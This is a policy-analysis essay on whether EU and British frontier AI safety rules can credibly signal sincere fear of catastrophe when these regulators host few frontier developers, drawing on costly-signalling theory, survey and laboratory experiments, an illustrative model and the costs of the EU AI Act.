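# What AI safety rules signal when the regulator has few or no frontier developers

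## Who builds frontier AI, who regulates it, and what is a costly signal?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general AI models of the day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese. The European Union has the most detailed law on such models and one developer close to the frontier. Britain runs one of the leading state institutes for testing the models, and an American company owns its best-known AI laboratory.

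Laws and institutes of this kind exist partly because some people in government believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by escaping its developers' control. Other governments would like to know how firmly they believe it. An official in Washington or Beijing could take the EU's rules as evidence of real alarm. The same official could also reason that the EU gave up little by being strict, because it had few developers to hold back, and that a government with no fear of AI might have passed the same law to gain influence over foreign technology companies. Which reading is right depends a good deal on who bears the burden of the rules, and therefore on where the developers are.

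### Where the developers are

On 3 December 2026 the strongest publicly available model was Claude Fable 5.2, made by the American company Anthropic. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) were behind closed ones on that day. Each lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of AI capability. The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures compare public models, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have had private ones at the same level sooner.

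Chinese developers stay within months of American ones with a far smaller stock of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting Chinese-made chips. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

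Europe has a small part of the remainder, though nobody seems to have a firm number for it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, uses roughly 5% of global AI computing capacity as a model input, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. A June 2026 analysis from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic site in Indiana. Counting chips by location also somewhat overstates how much capacity Europeans control. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and presumably own some of the chips in Europe.

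### Mistral and Google DeepMind

To say that Europe has no frontier developers is therefore roughly true, and there are two companies for which the "roughly" matters.

The first is Mistral, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in Paris in April 2023 after leaving Google DeepMind and Meta. In October 2026 it released Large 4, which Mistral describes as its largest and most capable model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company trained it on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France, which a Mistral executive called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Large 4 scored 41% by Mistral's own figures, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives it 26 points on a broader index of nine evaluations. That put it tenth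 of the 23 models in one comparison, behind the closed frontier models and the leading Chinese open models, as Maier (2026) notes in *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

Raschka gives no lag in days for Mistral. But if the best Chinese open model is about three months behind and Large 4 is weaker than that model, the European lag is probably longer than three months. Whether Mistral counts as a frontier developer depends on how far behind a company can be and still be "near" the frontier. It is at least a serious follower, so the EU has one company with hopes of catching up at stake when it regulates.

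Google DeepMind is the harder case. It is based in London and works on Google's leading models, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. A host jurisdiction, the country or union where a frontier developer has its headquarters and does its main development work, normally has more sway over that developer than anyone else. In this case, the parent company's headquarters and the laboratory are in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds such splits throughout the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in it, while production on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern. The report argues that neither headquarters nor production alone gives a government control.

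Foreign observers may not care about these distinctions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts wrote about AlphaGo, the program from London-based DeepMind that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing still sees the company this way, it might view a British rule that burdened Google DeepMind as a rule about an American company, even though some of the jobs and tax revenue at risk would be British.

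A host government can force a developer to suspend access to its models, as the United States did in June 2026, when an export-control directive made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Nolan reports that business customers now worry about being cut off, and Mistral markets its open models partly by appealing to that worry.

### What the EU and Britain have

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have extra duties. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties, and companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they meet them.

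Britain has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

### Signals, cheap and costly

A signal is an action from which others can learn something about the actor that they cannot observe directly. On online freelance marketplaces, for example, employers cannot see how busy a freelancer is, so for years the platforms provided a free indicator where workers could state how many hours a week they had for new work. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that the indicator was useful at first, and workers who showed high availability received more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. In time, however, 88.6% of workers were claiming thirty hours or more regardless of how busy they were, and those who claimed to be fully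 available accepted invitations barely more often than those who did not.

The indicator had become cheap talk, a statement that costs the same, usually nothing, whether or not it is true. The researchers then studied a paid badge. Charging for it might help because a freelancer with empty weeks can expect to earn the price back in new work, while one who is fully booked would be paying for invitations that he or she has to turn down. At the right price, only the first will buy the badge. That makes it a costly signal, one that an actor without the claimed motive (or, here, without the free time) would find too expensive to send. The price has to deter such actors, so an employer learns no more from a badge that someone else pays for than from the free indicator. The next section sets out exactly when costly signals work.

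Signals can also show different things. If the freelancer turns down a better-paid client to keep a month clear for this employer's project, that is reassurance. Between states, reassurance means convincing another government that one's aims are compatible with its own. If the two disagree over the fee and the freelancer goes without work for several weeks rather than accept less, that shows resolve, the willingness to accept losses rather than give way in a dispute. The standard example in international relations is mobilising troops in a crisis. Mobilising is expensive, so it shows the other side that the country is prepared to accept losses to get its way.

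Passing a safety rule might reassure others that a government will not be reckless with AI, and keeping it in force while a stronger country threatens retaliation might show resolve. A government can show resolve without reassuring others about AI, because states also stand firm over trade and tax rules that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

### Why rivals care whether the concern is sincere

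In a hypothetical case, two governments have companies racing to build more powerful AI. Each suspects that going too fast is dangerous and would accept a slower pace if the other did. A government is sincere if it regulates because it believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and insincere if it regulates only for other gains, such as protecting domestic companies or slowing a competitor. Both kinds will give the same speeches about safety, because speeches don't require them to give anything up.

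The other government can then make two mistakes. It can slow down to match an insincere rival and fall behind with nothing in return, or it can wrongly judge a sincere rival to be insincere and refuse to slow down, which exposes both countries to a risk that neither wanted. Better information about motives would make both mistakes less likely, so a rule that only a sincere government would pass could be useful to countries it does not bind.

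Patell and Guest describe a more dangerous version of the problem. Some writers expect that a country with sufficiently powerful AI could dominate all others. Even if this is impossible, rivals who believe it might attack first to prevent it, so the United States has an interest in convincing them that it would not use such power to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think this would be very hard if American dominance were certain, because an aggressive government could make almost any sacrifice to look harmless until it had the upper hand. They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, where an adversary who doubts that dominance is possible, or that the United States wants it, may need only a little extra confidence to hold back. They also note that a signal from any government, large or small, is evidence only of the intentions of the people now in office, and those people change.

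Neither the EU nor Britain is close to dominating anyone with AI, so neither has much need to reassure others that it won't. Washington and Beijing might instead want to learn whether European concern about catastrophe is firm enough to build an agreement on, or whether the rules are an industrial policy that the Europeans will loosen once they are offered the right concession.

### "Decoding Intentions" and the work since

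The brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), brought costly signals into AI policy. Earlier that year, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* had applied signalling to AI with a framework for companies, and stressed that a signal works only if its audience interprets it as intended. CSET's brief also addressed governments, and gave them four mechanisms to choose from. It took these from the political scientist Kai Quek and matched each with examples from AI.

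| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in *Decoding Intentions* |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking its word | Public commitments to test AI models; votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems; tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
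| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to offset them later | Investment in AI models that are easier to interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This definition fits the first row of the table better than the second, because the sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down. The broader definition above, a signal too costly for an actor without the claimed motive to send, covers all four rows.

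The size of the costs also matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which each mechanism could improve credibility when costs were high, but only reducible costs could when costs were low. This is a problem for a regulator whose rules cost it little, because licensing is in the sunk-cost row.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. The brief's three case studies cover military AI among the major powers, American government policy on "democratic AI" (AI designed around human rights and civil liberties), and companies' releases of large language models. None of them covers a government that mainly regulates other countries' developers.

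Later work has mostly focused on the leaders in frontier AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions what different "soft-commitments" would cost an AI developer, and whether anyone can develop models in a way that signals friendliness. In February 2026, Patell and Guest applied the four mechanisms to the United States. Researchers at the think tanks CSIS and RAND had already published shorter pieces on related ideas.

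CSET's example of licensing shows the gap. When a government makes its own country's developers apply for licences, it slows an industry that brings it revenue and military strength, and a rival can see the sacrifice. When the developers are in California, most of the direct burden falls on foreign companies and their shareholders. The government may still suffer in other ways, such as through delayed products or a quarrel with Washington, but that harm is harder for a rival to see and to distinguish from the ordinary effects of a trade dispute.

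## Must a government lead in AI for its safety rules to be believed?

A government without its own frontier developers can still send a credible signal by regulating AI, although a rival has an obvious reason to dismiss a safety law that mostly burdens companies in another country. The signal's credibility depends on whether a government with no fear of catastrophe would have found the rule too harmful to its own interests to pass. Hosting developers can make a rule harmful in this way, but so can other things, such as retaliation by a more powerful country.

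### Who has to bear the cost

Two of the four mechanisms in CSET's brief, tying hands and sinking costs, come from the political scientist James Fearon. In his account of tying hands, voters at home punish a leader who breaks a public commitment. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon analysed a simple game for each method and found that in equilibrium (when nobody could do better by changing strategy), leaders never bluff, meaning they never send a signal and then back down when another state challenges them. Leaders also did better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands made war more likely.

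Fearon noted that real leaders do not always fit this pattern, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) later gave one reason. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. In a model with both effects, some leaders can gain by bluffing. Safety rules also combine different kinds of costs. A government pays to set up an enforcement office, pays its staff every year, and would embarrass itself by repealing the rule. This mixture may give a rival good evidence, but probably not proof.

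The most useful statement of the credibility condition for AI rules is in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026), which stresses that a signal is credible only if a dishonest sender would lose something by sending it, even if an honest sender loses nothing. The more a dishonest sender would lose on balance, the more credible the signal.

Suppose a safety rule delays a new model by six months. A government that thinks the model could be dangerous may welcome the delay. A rival can treat the delay as evidence of that belief only if a government that didn't hold it would have minded the delay, perhaps because its businesses wanted the model or its own developer needed the income. Similarly, a large fine can badly hurt a company in California without giving Beijing any evidence of the regulator's motives, since an insincere government might have been happy to collect the money.

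Yoder also explains why honest governments sometimes don't send a reassuring signal. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by promising to, because they expect to keep the promise. But reassuring a rival usually means giving up something that an honest government also values, such as weapons it might need against a third country. Some honest governments will decide that this is too much to give up, so a rival cannot safely conclude that a government is insincere just because it hasn't sent the signal.

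### Why a rule that everyone would pass teaches nothing

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on the problem. Suppose an official in Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that a foreign government is sincere, and that government then passes a safety rule. The official's new estimate should be:

P(sincere, given the rule) = (0.4 × p) ÷ (0.4 × p + 0.6 × q)

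Here p is the share of sincere governments that would pass such a rule, and q is the share of insincere ones that would.

If 40 of 100 governments are sincere, 60 are insincere, and 90% of each kind would pass the rule, then 36 sincere and 54 insincere governments pass it. Sincere governments make up 36 of the 90 that pass it, or 40%, which is the same as the official's initial estimate. Theorists call it pooling when both kinds act alike and nobody learns anything from what they do.

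If 90% of sincere governments and 80% of insincere ones would pass the rule, then 36 sincere governments and 48 insincere ones would pass it, and the official's estimate that the government is sincere rises only from 40% to 43%. If only 20% of insincere governments would pass it, the numbers are 36 and 12, and the estimate rises to 75%. The second case is close to separation, where only sincere governments pass the rule.

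The sincere governments behaved identically in the last two cases, so the difference came entirely from the insincere ones. Even if every sincere government passed the rule, an official who expected 80% of insincere governments to pass it too could not put the chance that a government passing it was sincere above 45%. Making a law longer or stricter therefore improves the signal only if it stops governments that don't believe in the danger from passing it.

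Refusing to pass a popular rule can reveal more about a government's sincerity than passing it. If 80% of insincere governments would pass the rule, 16 of the 100 governments refuse, and 4 of those 16 are sincere. When a government refuses, the official should therefore lower the estimated chance that it is sincere from 40% to 25%. That 15-point drop is much larger than the three-point rise when a government passes the rule.

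### How people respond to costly signals

Quek tested whether real people respond to costs as a careful observer using Bayes' rule would, for the four kinds of cost that CSET later applied to AI. The kinds differ in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and in whether its size depends on what the sender does next. Fearon's two methods cover only two of the four.

In December 2017 Quek ran survey experiments with 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and about one kind of cost attached to the threat. On a scale from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), the cost was 0, 2 or 10. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6. These were the average ratings:

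| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost brought slightly lower ratings than no cost, except with reducible costs, though the differences were not statistically significant. Quek relates this to Fearon's conjecture that a small, half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a large one.

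Even a high installment cost was not significantly more convincing than none. This is a problem for regulators, because much of the cost of a safety rule arrives year by year, in staff salaries and in products that are delayed or never released. Quek suggests that people give less weight to future costs. A sender that pays in installments can also often stop paying, so it may need to tie its hands in some way to persuade others that it will continue.

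These participants were judging a threat of war between two imaginary countries, which is quite different from a Chinese ministry assessing a European law. However, Quek cites earlier research by Keren Yarhi-Milo and colleagues in which a sample of elites responded to costly signals much as the public did. The larger difference is that Quek tested threats, whereas a government that regulates out of fear of catastrophe wants to reassure.

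### Kydd's model of reassurance and a laboratory test

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which presents the standard model of reassurance, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models two states that each decide twice whether to cooperate, without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. In one example, a benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a partner that cooperates. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind gets 0 if neither state cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates and the other cheats.

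When the two states begin with little trust, the outcome depends on how high the stakes are in the first round compared with the second. If they are very low, a hostile state may cooperate at first because it gives up little and may win trust that it can abuse when more is at stake. If they are very high, even a benign state is too afraid of being cheated to cooperate. Somewhere in between, a benign state will risk cooperating, but a hostile one will not pass up the chance to cheat. Kydd's theory implies that this middle range exists however little the two states trust each other, because both kinds of state lose equally from being cheated but only the hostile kind prefers cheating.

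Yoder and Haynes tested this at Purdue University with 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, who played the game for money over 18 sessions and produced 8,046 observations. The researchers paired players at random and gave each one either benign or hostile incentives. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 when both cooperated and $0.67 for cheating, while a hostile player earned $0.67 when both cooperated and $1 for cheating. Players knew the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds) but not their partner's actual type. First-round payments ranged from a fifth of the second-round payments to double them. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and stated how confident they were.

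Cooperation was better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. If the three levels of trust were equally common, about half of all players were benign, so seeing a partner cooperate at the lowest stakes was only slightly better evidence than seeing no move. Players noticed the difference, and their trust in a partner who had cooperated rose more when the stakes had been higher.

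But players cooperated much less than the theory implies. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two benign players should, according to the theory, always have cooperated in the second round. With all levels of trust pooled, their highest cooperation rate was just over 40%, when the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second. Even at the highest level of trust, the rate peaked at 54%. When trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

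Some of this was excessive pessimism. Benign players refused to cooperate in the first round in 43.4% of the cases where cooperating was the better choice. Those who refused also drew more pessimistic conclusions when a partner cooperated. Their trust rose by about 19 percentage points and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 25 points and 79% for those who had cooperated.

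A country with few frontier developers is somewhat like a player in a low-stakes first round. It gives up little by behaving well, so its good behaviour is weak evidence. The comparison is loose, because the players risked their own money on a partner's choice, whereas a regulator without developers has little for a rival to exploit. The results on pessimism may apply better to regulators. If students playing for a dollar discounted good evidence, suspicious officials in a technology race could well do the same, and the 75% in the Bayes example may be more than a regulator can expect.

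### An illustrative model of a safety rule

A small model can show where the cost of a safety rule might come from when the government hosts few developers. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A government decides whether to pass a rule, and six quantities affect the decision:

- b is the domestic gain from passing it, such as popularity with voters or influence over foreign companies. Both kinds of government receive this.
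- v is the value that a sincere government would place on governing all frontier AI. An insincere government places no value on this.
- g is the share of frontier AI that the rule governs, wherever the developers are.
- k is what regulating would cost a country that hosted the whole frontier.
- s is the share of the frontier that the country actually hosts.
- r is any cost that others impose in response, such as tariffs.

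Either kind of government pays ks + r for the rule. An insincere government gains b and passes the rule if b is larger than that cost. A sincere government gains b + vg, because it also values the safety that the rule brings. The rule therefore separates the two kinds only if its cost lies between these amounts:

b < ks + r < b + vg

The table shows six cases with v = 6 and k = 8. The two net-gain columns show each kind of government's gain minus the cost.

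| Case | s | g | r | b | Cost | Insincere net gain | Sincere net gain | Who passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers, no reach abroad | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Both |
| Host of half the frontier | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 | Sincere only |
| Reach without retaliation | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7 | Both |
| Reach with retaliation | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | −1.4 | 4 | Sincere only |
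| Reach, retaliation and protectionist gain | 0.05 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 6 | Both |
| Retaliation without reach | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | −1.4 | −1.1 | Neither |

A government does not need to lead in AI for its safety rules to be believed. If it hosts half of frontier AI development, its rules are credible because an insincere government in its position would lose more by regulating its own companies than it would gain from being believed. If a rule covers only domestic developers, this loss exceeds the gain once the country hosts more than a quarter of frontier development.

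Reach over foreign developers has no such effect. Raising g from 0.05 to 0.9 makes the rule far more attractive to a sincere government, but an insincere one passes it as readily as before, because what it gains and loses by doing so hasn't changed. In practice, reach could make matters worse, since a rule that binds foreign companies may give the regulator influence over them, which raises b.

Reach gives a sincere government a reason to put up with retaliation. With r = 3 and almost no reach, even a sincere government would give up, because it would face heavy retaliation to govern only 5% of the frontier. If the rule governs 90%, the same retaliation is worth accepting. A lead is therefore one of several things that can make a rule a sacrifice for the government. Reach alone is not enough to make a rule informative, but reach combined with retaliation from outside can be.

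A protectionist gain can undo this result. If the rule also shields a domestic company from foreign competition, and the government values that at another 2, b rises from 2 to 4. Retaliation of 3 then no longer deters an insincere government, and both kinds pass the rule again. Standing up to a foreign power can also be popular at home, in which case retaliation raises b and offsets some of its own deterrent effect.

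If a government did not expect retaliation when it passed a rule, the threat of retaliation cannot have deterred it, so a rival learns nothing from the retaliation about why the government passed the rule. The rival may still learn something about why the government keeps the rule by watching whether it repeals it once the tariffs arrive, since they give an insincere government a reason to do so.

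In the model, k is the actual cost, but a government acts on what it believes the cost to be. In the United States, many politicians believe the cost is high, or at least talk as if they do. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies use the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to win was not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". If American politicians mean what they say, an American safety rule would be a strong signal, because they would be accepting what they see as a serious handicap.

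The same belief can prevent the signal. If k is 12 rather than 8, a government hosting half the frontier gives up 6 to pass a rule that is worth only 5 to a sincere government, so neither kind of government passes it. The absence of strict rules in a leading country is then poor evidence that its government is unconcerned.

Real governments would divide less neatly than those in the table. Insincere governments would differ in how much they gained from a rule, so a higher cost would deter only some of them. Raising the cost might therefore reduce the share of insincere governments that pass the rule from 80% to 20%, the figures in the two Bayes examples. Only evidence can show how large the costs are for the European Union and how much American pressure adds to them.

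### Does a rule bind developers that do not exist yet?

Someone could object that the model counts only the developers a country has today, while a law usually outlasts the market it was written for. If a country with few developers passes a strict rule now and later produces a frontier company, the rule will burden that company too. On this view, the government has committed itself when doing so was easy, and a rival should give it credit for the sacrifice it may have to make later.

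The argument has some force. If the country with wide reach, no retaliation and 5% of the frontier has a one-in-five chance of soon hosting half the frontier, its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.12. That is nearly three times its current cost of 0.4 but still well below the 2 that an insincere government gains. The chance would have to be above 44% to deter an insincere government.

Even this assumes that the rule will still be in force when it starts to impose the extra cost. An insincere government can plan to repeal it, or add an exemption, as soon as a national company needs one. If the government thinks it has an even chance of escaping the extra cost this way, the chance of hosting half the frontier would have to be above 89%. Quek found the same commitment problem in installment costs, which the sender promises to pay in the future but can stop paying.

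An EU law is harder to undo than a single ministry's policy, because amending it generally takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments. But those who would have to agree are likely to include the people who most want a European frontier company to succeed.

Voters might not punish the change either. Yoder reviews experiments in which the public penalised leaders less for breaking assurances to another country than for breaking threats, or did not penalise them at all. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about American promises not to misuse powerful AI, since voters may not object to a broken promise that appears to benefit the United States. Some voters would probably approve if their government relaxed a safety rule to save a promising local company.

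Yoder's work on rising powers gives another reason for caution. A weak state often cooperates because stronger states would otherwise punish it, so its cooperation is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. In the early 2000s, China had done little to challenge the international order, but American observers could take little comfort from this, because even a China that intended to challenge the order later had good reason to wait while it was growing.

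A country without frontier developers avoids putting growth ahead of safety mainly because it has no leading company to favor. Its strict rules are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if they threatened its own best company. Patell and Guest add that the gains from powerful AI could be so large that penalties which look serious today would seem trivial later. A fine or a diplomatic embarrassment might deter a government from helping a company that is a year behind, but not from helping one that is about to take the lead.

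The future-developer argument is strongest for a country that already has a serious AI developer behind the frontier and a law it would struggle to change. France, which has Mistral, has more to lose from a strict European rule than a country with no AI company. For most states without frontier developers, the future loss is too uncertain and too easy to avoid to show much about their motives.

### What domestic reforms can show a foreign rival

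Other research might seem more encouraging for regulators with few or no frontier developers, because it suggests that governments can build trust abroad through decisions at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's domestic choices can affect their international reputation, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. Their theory is about what other states expect a leader to do in a crisis, so it is closer to resolve than to reassurance, but domestic choices have also reassured rivals.

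Kydd related his model to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Some of the events that changed Western minds took place inside the Soviet Union. In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later recalled that the release had made an impression on some of Gorbachev's most severe sceptics. The Soviet government later relaxed censorship and allowed some private business. American officials took these changes as a sign that Gorbachev's aims had become more compatible with their own, even though none of them reduced the number of Soviet missiles.

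A well-meaning government that distrusts its rival can make reforms like these more easily than it can cut arms. If one country destroys missiles and the other does not, the first is worse off, so even a well-meaning government may be afraid to go first. The benefits of a freer press depend mostly on whether the government wants one, and much less on what its rival does.

When a country slows its own frontier developers, a rival can use the time to overtake them, so the decision is risky in much the same way as an arms cut. A country with few developers can pass a strict rule without giving rivals such as China or the United States that chance, so a sincere government there has less excuse for holding back.

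An insincere government there has little reason to hold back either, which makes its position different from that of an insincere Soviet leader in Gorbachev's place. A hard-liner would have hated to free Sakharov or loosen censorship, because both weakened the party's control. In the model's terms, b would have been negative for such a leader, so the reforms were informative even apart from any other disadvantages. A government that does not believe in AI catastrophe has no comparable reason to dislike a law on American AI companies, and may like the influence it brings. It would be more reluctant to pass a rule that kept the newest models away from its own businesses for a year.

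## What do frontier AI rules cost the European Union?

In the illustrative model, regulating the frontier cost a country with 5% of it only 0.4, far too little to deter an insincere government from doing so. The EU's rules on frontier models also seem to have cost Europeans little so far. The AI Act as a whole costs more, but most of that cost comes from its rules on things like hiring software and credit scoring, which have little to do with catastrophe.

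The Act's "high-risk" rules apply to AI systems with sensitive uses, whoever trained the underlying model. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a bank decide on a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. A bank in Milan can therefore have duties under the Act without having trained a model. The frontier rules apply to developers of general-purpose models, most of whom are foreign.

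Strict frontier rules could still hurt Europe. European developers have to comply with them, European businesses may get new AI later than they otherwise would, and European companies may find it harder to reach the frontier.

### European developers

The strictest duties apply to developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model against attack and report serious incidents to the Commission, according to a summary by the news agency Agence Europe when negotiators agreed the rules. Below that threshold, developers mainly have to document their models and publish summaries of the training data. The agreement exempted most open-source developers from these lighter duties too, which benefited Mistral.

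In March 2024, as the European Parliament prepared to approve the Act, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only AI system in the world above the threshold. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and may have missed one or two other American models. Even so, the strictest duties don't seem to have applied to any European company at the time.

The EU's frontier AI rules probably apply to Mistral now. A 10-megawatt cluster like the one that trained its Large 4 model could run roughly 7,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which at ordinary efficiency would reach the rules' threshold of 10^25 calculations in about six weeks.

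The companies' own accounts of the burden have changed over time. After the negotiations, Mistral's Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis, the head of the German developer Aleph Alpha, called it "fine". By July 2025, just before the model duties began, BeBeez was reporting a call for a pause whose signatories included the founders of Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. These statements are weak evidence of the actual burden, because companies have reason to sound content after winning concessions and alarmed when asking for a pause.

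A better argument is that the duties are heavier for Mistral than for its American competitors, because much of the work of testing and documenting a model takes about as many people in a small company as in a large one. *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, published by the French think tank IRIS, warns that the Act could help the largest American companies because they can afford to comply. An accountant could in principle add up what Mistral spends on compliance, but it would be much harder to estimate what its engineers would otherwise have built in the time they spent on it.

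### European businesses that use AI

For businesses that use AI, the frontier rules have only indirect effects, for example if a foreign developer raises its prices or delays a new model's release in Europe. The high-risk rules affect these businesses directly, and the best evidence that those rules are expensive comes from the EU itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI omnibus, states that delays in preparing for the high-risk rules had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and that starting the rules on time would have risked significantly higher costs. This is more persuasive than a company's complaint, although the EU institutions needed to justify a delay when they wrote it.

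Large industrial companies had complained too. Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy were among the signatories of the July 2025 call for a pause.

Nobody can yet measure how much the main high-risk duties slow adoption, because those duties have not taken effect. Any slowdown they have caused so far would have to come from companies preparing for them or waiting to see what they require. Researchers can ask managers in surveys why they held back, but a manager who hasn't bought an AI tool may have several reasons and may cite the law because it sounds respectable.

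The rules may also help. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that clear rules encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review of research on environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Environmental regulation is a distant comparison for frontier AI. But if the argument is right, European rules are better policy and weaker evidence that the government behind them fears catastrophe, since a government without that fear would have even less reason to avoid them.

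### Catching up with the frontier

The third possible cost is the largest and the hardest to estimate. Supporters of a European AI industry fear that the Act will prevent the EU from ever having a frontier developer. Europe's field has certainly shrunk. Fortune (2025) reported in January that well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral almost alone.

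The AI Act is unlikely to be the main reason. Its duties for model developers began only in August 2025, just over six months after that report, and Britain has no such law. The Act may have deterred some investors before then, and British companies that sell in the EU must follow its rules, so the comparison with Britain is imperfect. Still, if the Act were the main reason, British start-ups should have done noticeably better than German ones.

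Other obstacles look more important. One is Europe's small share of the world's computing capacity. Another is a shortage of skilled staff. *European AI*, Mistral AI's plan for a stronger European industry, asks for joint university and industry doctorates and incentives to keep researchers in Europe. European start-ups also rely on their largest competitors to reach customers. Euronews (2025) describes a study by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, in which nine of twelve start-ups hosted their models on platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. When the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to manage its digital archives, it could choose only from models available through Amazon's cloud service.

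Measuring the Act's own effect would require knowing how many frontier developers Europe would have had without it. A frontier company could be worth so much that even a one-percentage-point fall in the chance of having one might outweigh all compliance costs. Someone optimistic about European AI can therefore think the frontier rules are very expensive, and no available evidence would prove them wrong. Governments act on such beliefs, as France and Germany did in 2023.

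### The foundation-model dispute of 2023

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of what were then called foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Mistral was two months old. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, it soon had access that few companies with 22 employees get, including a meeting with the head of the Commission's digital department and a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron.

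Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. As minister, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from the United States. In 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

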